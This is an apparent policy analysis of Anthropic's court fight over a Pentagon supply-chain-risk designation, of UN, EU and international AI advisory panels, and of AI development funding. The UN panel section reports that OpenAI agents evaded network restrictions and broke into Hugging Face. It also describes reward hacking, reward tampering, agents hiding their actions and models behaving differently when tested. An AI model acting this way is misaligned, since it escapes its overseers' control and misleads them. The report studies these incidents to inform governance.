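To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Lin thought the evidence of motive was overwhelming. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post. Michael's memo, the only analysis behind the designation, cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

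The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term. The majority accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected but found no connection between the speech and the exclusion.

The best evidence for the majority is Hegseth's ultimatum. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting the term. The timing is not conclusive, because Amodei had already criticised military uses of AI in a January essay and a newspaper interview, but the threat did concern the contract.

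Lin answered this by pointing to the government lawyers' own claim that the department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the fear by signing, and its refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation. The argument exposes an inconsistency in the government's position, but it is better evidence of what the lawyers argued months later than of what Hegseth wanted in February.

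The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered both posts and the § 3252 designation, including a boycott that had no legal basis, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713. A court could consistently find that the boycott was a punishment and that the narrower exclusion was a contractual decision. But Lin found that the § 3252 designation was retaliation too, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day, so it is difficult to see how both courts can be right about the designations.

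Lin did reject one of Anthropic's constitutional arguments, holding that the company had not shown that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic had relied on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, for that claim. A president may have wide authority over what agencies buy and still violate the First Amendment by using that authority to punish a critic.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

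The department's strongest argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, but they have no such power over Anthropic. A commander who relies on software to intercept a missile needs to know that it will work, without first consulting a usage policy. Michael claimed in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it would be an alarming way to run a military operation. Lin pointed out that the remark concerned exceptions to the two limits, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

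In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic agrees that the military should make military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". On this view, Anthropic is like an aircraft maker that won't certify a plane for flying in ice. The military can buy from another company, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's post.

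Excluding a supplier goes much further than choosing another one. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures by then.

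Nobody in the litigation disputes that the department can stop buying Claude. Lin's injunction left it free to switch suppliers and to end its contracts lawfully. But the department needed to justify the additional step of excluding Anthropic from other companies' defence work.

The best justification for calling Anthropic a threat to the country was that it could still be a subcontractor, so Claude might remain in software the department bought from other companies even if the department cancelled its own agreements. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The department could also have removed Claude from its weapons by listing in its contracts the models it would not accept, without calling Anthropic a threat.

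### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also objects to the lack of process before the designation, which it maintains was retaliation.

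The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that lets an agency treat a supplier's safety restrictions as a security risk.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also listed the case as ongoing in November.

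In the meantime, the department can use § 4713 against Anthropic but not § 3252. Steptoe reports that by 19 October the department had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even then, the ban covers work on that contract, and the contractor can generally keep using Claude elsewhere in its business.

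The surviving exclusion, under § 4713, could be broader than the § 3252 exclusion Lin struck down. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal alert, the Justice Department told Lin that § 3252 would not stop a contractor from using a generally licensed Claude model to write software for a national security system. The standard contract clause for § 4713 orders bars contractors from using an excluded product to perform the contract, which would seem to include writing that software.

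### What does this mean for other developers?

According to Mondaq's analysis, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can now count as "manipulation" if they might deny or disrupt something the government needs. Nearly every frontier developer uses all three. If a military user needed Astra to write an exploit and it refused, the department could make much the same argument about OpenAI.

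That doesn't make a designation likely. In Anthropic's case, the department had a public confrontation, two incidents to cite and a war under way. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" gives the department much less reason to act. But the majority's reasoning also covers refusals learned in training, and a developer cannot remove those by signing a contract. The safest course for a company that wants defence work is probably to accept that term and also train a separate version that refuses very little.

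Civilian agencies can also use § 4713. GSA dropped its proposed ban on refusals based on a vendor's own policies, but an agency that dislikes a model's refusals could now try to call them a supply chain risk. The agency would need a national security reason, and the courts might defer less to a housing agency than to the military in wartime.

Developers also have to consider what they say in public. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of frontier models. Their worry is reasonable because developers know more than anyone else about where their models fail, and a company that tells the Pentagon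 its model is unsafe for some task must now consider whether officials will treat the warning as a threat.

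## What influence do advisory panels have without the power to bind?

Much of the argument over Claude was about whether Anthropic had the technical ability to change the model after delivering it. The judges had to rely largely on what the two sides told them. An advisory panel can give judges, ministers and legislators an account that neither side wrote, but can't require them to use it.

Advice that isn't binding can still influence policy in four ways. Governments without their own experts can use it as a shared evidence base, so they depend less on company briefings. A panel that reports to a regular meeting can help set the agenda. It can also warn the public, and voters or journalists may then press officials to respond. Finally, a law can make an expert finding formally prompt an official to act. The United Nations panel on AI relies on the first three, while the European Union's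 panel also has the fourth.

### The UN panel's mandate and members

In September 2024, a group of UN advisers proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). UN members agreed to create one that month but took almost a year to settle the details. The General Assembly adopted the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025.

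The main task of the UN's AI scientific panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, according to CADE Project's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The panel reviews existing research rather than running its own experiments. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*, its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, currently the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers only non-military AI, so it could explain why language models fail but could not assess the Pentagon's plans to use one in a weapon.

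Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations over the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, and they limited UN staff to administrative support. Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its working rules.

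UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people for the UN's scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments and objected strongly to the panel's creation. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* notes that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The panel still has two members from the United States, and two from China.

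### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security and human rights (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act.

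A panel's comparisons between studies are probably among its most useful contributions for a government with few specialists. For example, the panel compared a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young Americans in AI-exposed jobs with Danish data that showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A minister who saw only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The panel inferred that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

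The panel also gave figures for the concentration of AI. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The panel said Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI might help.

The panel acknowledged that its evidence was weak. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The members wrote that without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft receive, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

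A non-prescriptive panel can describe that problem but can't tell governments to solve it. Guterres was free to urge action, and UN News (2026) quotes him at the launch telling governments "do not wait" and saying, "We can no longer say we did not know." The report's main political effect may be that an official who ignores a published warning will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

### The September brief on AI agents

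The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The members used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio identified three conditions for it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had occurred together in a real system for the first time that summer.

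The brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains how training can produce such goals. Developers often train agents by rewarding high scores. An agent may then learn to get a high score without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

The panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, a problem OpenAI could fix with ordinary security work. It was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Stronger network controls may not be enough if agents learn to plan around them.

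The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations. Shared incident reporting looks especially useful because, as the panel noted, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gave the public a simpler message that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A UN News article, which appears on Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), said instead that "current firewalls" were unravelling. A firewall is one kind of network security, but the panel's concern was much broader. A short, alarming phrase helps a warning spread, but editors can change its meaning.

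### What governments did with the findings

The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the panel must present its findings at each session. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the preliminary report came out, which left delegations little time to study it. Richardson, a delegate, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2* that about 100 countries attended.

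The best evidence that anyone used the panel's report is wording in the summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The panel had argued that the AI divide concerns countries' capacity to influence AI as well as their access to it. In UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs list emerging agreement on building "capacity, not access alone". The idea is common in UN discussions, so the co-chairs may have got it elsewhere.

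On the day the panel released its September brief, 22 leaders issued a joint appeal, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

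The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, since Finland had two signatories and another was the president of the European Commission. This is more accurate than the 21 or 22 countries that news outlets reported. The United States and China were missing, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes.

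Guterres welcomed both the brief and the leaders' call, but the call is weak evidence of the panel's influence. It does not mention the panel, and the leaders presumably agreed on the wording before the brief appeared. They cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives", and executives had been very vocal that month. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that Amodei had days earlier called for slower development. Treasury Secretary Bessent, speaking to reporters on the sidelines of the General Assembly, was responding to an AI company, which he said wanted the government to relieve it of liability.

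The same problem arises with the White House Accord, which came eight days after the brief. The companies' promise to keep their models from hacking was probably prompted much more by the Hugging Face breach than by a panel whose appointment the Trump administration had opposed.

No law, presidential order or contract term appears to rest on the panel's findings so far, though five months is a short time to expect one. The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test of the panel's influence. Joris de Mooij explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those will feed into a UN review in September 2027. The panel's next annual report is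 due in time for the May meeting, and governments could choose whether to include any of its findings in the common understandings.

### The EU panel's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act gives expert advice a more definite role by having the European Commission select a scientific panel to advise its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission's rules allow up to 60 members.

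Article 90 lets this panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which bring additional duties. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the provider. The Commission then informs a board of member states' representatives and may use its enforcement powers to assess the matter.

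The Act uses the word "may", so the Commission can receive an alert and do nothing. But an alert is harder to ignore than a general report because it concerns a particular model, goes to officials with power over the provider, and leaves a record of what they knew.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued an alert, though it may have done so privately, since Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish one. The mechanism has also had little time to work, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The Hugging Face breach was not clearly grounds for an alert, because one of the models involved was unreleased and the Act's duties mostly concern models placed on the EU market.

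### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a separate series of reports on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

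Governments don't have to respond to the report, and its findings give regulators no new powers, but it does reach people who can act on it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026) describes a summit session where Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, discussed the report. Beaumont's institute tests frontier models, so it could run a new experiment to address a gap in the evidence without waiting for a treaty.

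Bengio chairs this report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the two bodies review much of the same research. Any agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups. The UN panel's mandate is broader, though, and includes AI's effects on development and culture.

| | UN panel | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
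| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | The European Commission | The report's leadership; governments nominate a separate advisory panel | Governments nominate experts, and an elected bureau selects authors |
| Usual output | An annual report and shorter briefs | Advice and alerts to the AI Office | A report about once a year | A full assessment every six or seven years |
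| Do governments approve the text? | No | No | No | Yes, for the summaries for policymakers |
| What follows formally | A presentation to the Global Dialogue | The Commission may investigate after an alert | Nothing | Reports inform climate negotiations |

### Speed, politics and company data

The UN panel has been quick, though critics often complain that expert panels are slow. It published its preliminary report just under four months after its first meeting, and the September brief about two months after the Hugging Face breach. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

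Even an annual report can become outdated quickly. The panel cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold in the year between reports. An EU alert could avoid this delay because it need not wait for a publication date, but nobody has yet shown publicly how fast the alert process works.

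The complaint about political appointments has some basis. The UN resolution requires regional and gender balance, governments fought over nominations, and the Assembly voted on the members. But Guterres chose the list, members serve in a personal capacity, and governments do not approve the panel's text. Its findings on concentration and developer goodwill were unflattering to the United States and its companies. The American objection weakens the panel's standing with the government that matters most, but it does not show that politics distorted the science. The EU panel faces a different risk because the Commission chooses the experts who may later urge it to act.

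Dependence on companies is the most serious of these criticisms. Oweke counts four UN panel members who work mainly for large American technology firms. This creates a conflict of interest, although the four might bring useful expertise and cannot outvote the other 36. The panel's limited access to evidence is a bigger problem. For the September brief, it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It had no power to inspect OpenAI's systems itself.

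The panel's report of 1 July warned that science could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions. OpenAI's agents had been getting around network restrictions since May, but the panel could not report this because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it.

The International AI Safety Report has the same limitation, even though its experts control the text. The EU's scientific panel is better placed, at least in law. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it ask the Commission to demand information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work. If the developer refused, it would have to deal with a regulator.

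### Is the climate panel a good model?

The IPCC shows that advice without binding force can shape policy. Its first assessment, in 1990, contributed to the UN climate convention that governments agreed two years later. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This makes the process slow, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it. The UN's AI panel gave up this advantage for speed and independence.

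The comparison with climate science does not hold for evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, and different groups can check one another's results, but the most important evidence about frontier AI is held inside a few companies. The panel also warned that models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

Fewer parties also make the decisions about frontier AI than about greenhouse gas emissions. Almost every country produces greenhouse gases, so broad agreement is valuable even when some large emitters resist. By contrast, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An AI agreement could therefore be easier to reach, because fewer parties would have to change what they do, but a large majority in the General Assembly counts for less. China supported the panel's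 appointment, the United States opposed it, and neither signed the September call.

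## What do development funds buy, and on what conditions?

Most of the governments that voted for the UN panel have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. They can still influence which AI systems their ministries, schools and companies use, provided they can pay for computers, data and trained staff. Poorer governments often need somebody else's money for this, and the funder then has a say in who gets computing power and whose models people use by default. (Funders can also withhold money, as Washington has tried to do with broadband grants to American states.)

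Finance is "tied" when the recipient must spend it on goods or services from the funder's country, and "untied" when the recipient can buy from anyone. Untied money can still carry conditions. For example, a donor might pay for a national computing centre in instalments as the country trains engineers to run it, but let the country choose the supplier.

### The Global Fund for AI

The UN advisers who proposed the scientific panel in September 2024 also proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments were more cautious and asked the Secretary-General only for "voluntary financing options" that took the advisers' idea into account, in a request reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. He replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

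That report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few specialists and little usable data, while tier 4 countries develop large models themselves. The Fund would start with tiers 0 and 1, and would try to give each country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

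The report suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. By February 2026 Guterres had settled on $3 billion. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he calls this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The UN counts 92 members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states, so an equal split of $3 billion would give each about $33 million. That could pay for training, rented computing and a modest national centre, but it is nowhere near enough to develop a frontier model.

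There is no public sign that anyone has pledged money to the Fund. In September, dpa-AFX (2026) still described it as something Guterres had called for. In November, participants at a summit in Barbados urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, for countries to share.

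One of the report's funding ideas is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of some transactions. Raising $3 billion for the Fund would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The report cites the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, but that charge took almost two decades to raise $2.5 billion. It was also a tax in countries such as France, whereas a platform could stop donating at any time.

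An administrative agent would handle the Fund's money. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and representatives of recipient countries would guide its decisions, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. The report proposes limiting commercial influence and closing the Fund once it has met its goals. It does not require recipients to buy from any donor's companies. It discusses the option of paying in stages as countries reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does.

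Governments have reasons to hesitate. The report warns that new AI funds may duplicate one another's work and compete for money. The UN already has pooled funds that could expand, although the advisers complained that these lacked AI expertise and did not always pay organisations outside the UN. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), which started in 2023, has since begun to let projects add partners from outside the UN.

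The United States also objects more broadly to UN involvement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI. This is a weak argument against the Fund, which would pay for computers and training, not control anyone's models. The United States may be reluctant for a more practical reason, which is that recipients could spend untied money on Chinese technology.

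### American packages

In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency in charge, quoted an official as saying the aim was global infrastructure built on American "technology, standards, and values".

The agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions. A group of companies must offer all five layers of an AI system: hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications. An American company must lead the group. The conditions on the contents are quite specific:

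- The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if US content makes up at least 51% of its value.
- Americans must generally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model.
- A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American-controlled company deploys and supports it, but no package can include an open-weight model from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
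- Companies based in those countries, or under their control, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners.

An American company could therefore build a package around a French open-weight model but not around one from China's DeepSeek. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model for its own home market.

None of these conditions specifies how a model should answer questions. The GSA clause calls for accuracy and objectivity from models the US government buys for its own use, while the export notice mostly regulates who owns the parts and how the seller secures them.

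The programme started slowly. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and some confusion before applications opened in April. Companies submitted 78, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) gives the count). Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".)

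Selected groups get help from diplomats, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders. The lenders include the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, and the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries. But the department does not guarantee a loan or a licence, and each lender applies its own rules, so the 33 selections do not commit any particular sum. By early December they were less than three weeks old, too recent to judge the programme by its results.

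Even completed sales may not show success. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have built a data centre in a rich country without help, federal support changes little. The case for public money is stronger where an American company would otherwise stay away or lose to a Chinese one.

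The administration also makes deals with individual governments. In November it agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That is many times the Global Fund's target, but the deal only permits companies to sell the chips. Qatar can afford to buy them, while a country that needs a grant would gain nothing from permission alone.

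### China's offers and Current AI

China has concentrated on training, new institutions and freely available models. In 2024 it promised ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025, and held early ones in Shanghai and Beijing. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. A signature shows political interest but doesn't oblige China to fund anything in particular.

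The UN and China also work together. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* reports that Shanghai's Fudan University took part in a UN-backed capacity-building network that started in Geneva in July. Later that month, Guterres warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could widen inequality between countries (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

China's open-weight models may matter more than any of this. A university in Nairobi can download one without negotiating with Beijing or joining an organisation, although it still needs computers and staff to run it. Chinese companies could later earn money from cloud services and support. But users can move the weights to another supplier's machines, so these models tie them to one supplier much less than closed models do.

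Current AI, by contrast, is a public-interest partnership meant to fund open datasets, open-source tools and ways of holding AI developers accountable. The French government, several foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with an announced $400 million, and it aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. If it pays for a speech dataset and publishes it, companies and researchers in any country can use the data without applying for a grant.

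| | Global Fund for AI | American export programme | Chinese cooperation | Current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money announced | A target of $3 billion, with no public pledges | No fixed sum; federal lenders decide case by case | No single headline sum | $400 million at launch, with a target of $2.5 billion |
| Intended recipients | Mostly the poorest countries | Foreign governments and companies that buy American packages | Mainly developing countries | Projects that build open data and tools |
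| Main conditions | Needs-based plans, possibly with payment in stages | American control of the main parts; no Chinese partners or open-weight models | They vary by project; anyone can download the open models | Public benefit and openness |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Still a proposal | 33 groups selected | Workshops and a new organisation | In operation since 2025 |

These sums are hard to compare because they mix grants, loans and sales. Large announcements can also produce little money. The UN's report notes that a 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, but warns that several such announcements did not identify a source of funding.

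### A worked example: Indonesia

Suppose the Indonesian government wants an AI assistant for rural health workers that can answer in Indonesian and Javanese. It can choose between a $100 million American package, financed by a US government loan, and a $100 million untied grant from a group of foundations. The rules described here for the American package are real. The Global Fund would probably not be the donor of the grant, since it plans to start with poorer countries.

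The package would probably give health workers a usable system sooner. One group would supply the computers, model, security and application, and American officials would give its export licences priority. If the system failed, the ministry would know whom to call. But Indonesia would have to repay the loan, and the package couldn't include a Chinese model or a local partner under Chinese control. The programme's notice does not stop Indonesia from using Chinese models in other projects.

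With the grant, Indonesia could choose each part separately. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has long estimated that tying aid raises a project's costs by 15% to 30%. At those rates, $100 million of tied finance would buy what $77 million to $87 million could buy on the open market. The difference might be smaller for AI hardware, because most buyers would choose American chips anyway.

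The grant would also leave Indonesia with more work, because its officials would have to hire engineers, combine parts from different suppliers, test the result and find money to keep it running. A white paper described in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) notes that most philanthropic grants last one to three years, but capable institutions take about a decade to build.

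An untied grant wouldn't free Indonesia from American conditions either. The November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The agency says chips sent to these countries are at higher risk of being diverted elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet the rule's reporting requirements. An Indonesian state data centre could therefore have to wait for a US licence to buy chips that an American cloud company could install nearby without one.

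If the assistant uses an open-weight model, engineers could replace it fairly easily after three years and test the new model on the same medical questions. AI Singapore, a national programme that builds models for South-East Asian languages, built on open models from Google and Meta before releasing a version based on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. A closed model can also be easy to replace if the application was designed to allow it. Moving years of patient records to another cloud is slower, and software written for one company's chips may need substantial changes to run on another's. The clinics' choice of system would not change the obligation to repay the loan.

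Indonesia might also be forced to switch. Another export order like the one Anthropic received in June could leave Indonesian health workers without their assistant, while an open-weight model on Indonesian computers would keep working. India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology as Washington moves away from a rules-based export system, according to an analysis listed on Just Security's *export controls* page.

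Indonesia would probably do best to combine the offers. On 30 November the American programme opened a second phase for individual deals, and IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese technology news report, explains that these need to cover only the layers each one requires. Indonesia could seek American hardware this way and spend the grant on local data, staff and an open-weight model. It should also insist on a contract that lets it take its data elsewhere in a usable form.

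Malawi would have much less choice. The UN's report says countries in the two lowest tiers find it extremely difficult to raise private investment, and an American company has little commercial reason to offer a full package there. Without a grant, such countries would probably have no project.

### Does the money change how models behave?

Funding affects which models people can use, and different models give different answers. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. An American agency has an interest in that finding, but the finding illustrates how a ministry's choice of supplier can affect what citizens read, even though the choice doesn't change the models themselves.

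Development funds could change models by paying for data that developers lack. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, according to Gates Foundation figures cited by Khaleej Times. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a November brief from the UN scientific panel, notes that users can also bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

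There is some evidence that paying for data helps. The Lacuna Fund, which foundations and Google's charitable arm support, helped researchers label names of people, places and organisations in texts in 20 African languages. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani et al., 2022) then tested models on languages they had not been trained to label. Training on the best-matched other language instead of English raised accuracy scores by an average of 14 points. The funded data made this change in the models' behaviour possible, but the models were small and the task was narrow.

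There is very little evidence on whether development funding changes how frontier models respond. A developer might use a publicly funded Yoruba dataset to improve its next model, but it would probably change many other things too. To isolate the dataset's effect, researchers would need the developer to train otherwise similar versions with and without it, which is expensive. There is even less evidence that the American export programme or Chinese cooperation has changed how a frontier model responds.

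The Global Fund might not settle the question either. Its proposed annual report would cover countries' AI capability, their use of AI and the effects on development, so it could record that a million more people had used a health assistant even if no one had checked whether the answers in their language were correct. The UN panel's brief recommends test questions written with native speakers. A funder could run these before paying for a system and again after each update.

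## Can a federal order or withheld money override state AI laws?

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump threatened to withhold broadband grants from states whose AI laws his administration dislikes. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but this covers only the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorised an agency to make, not a president's instructions to his own officials. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, advises that states can keep enforcing their AI laws until a court blocks a specific one.

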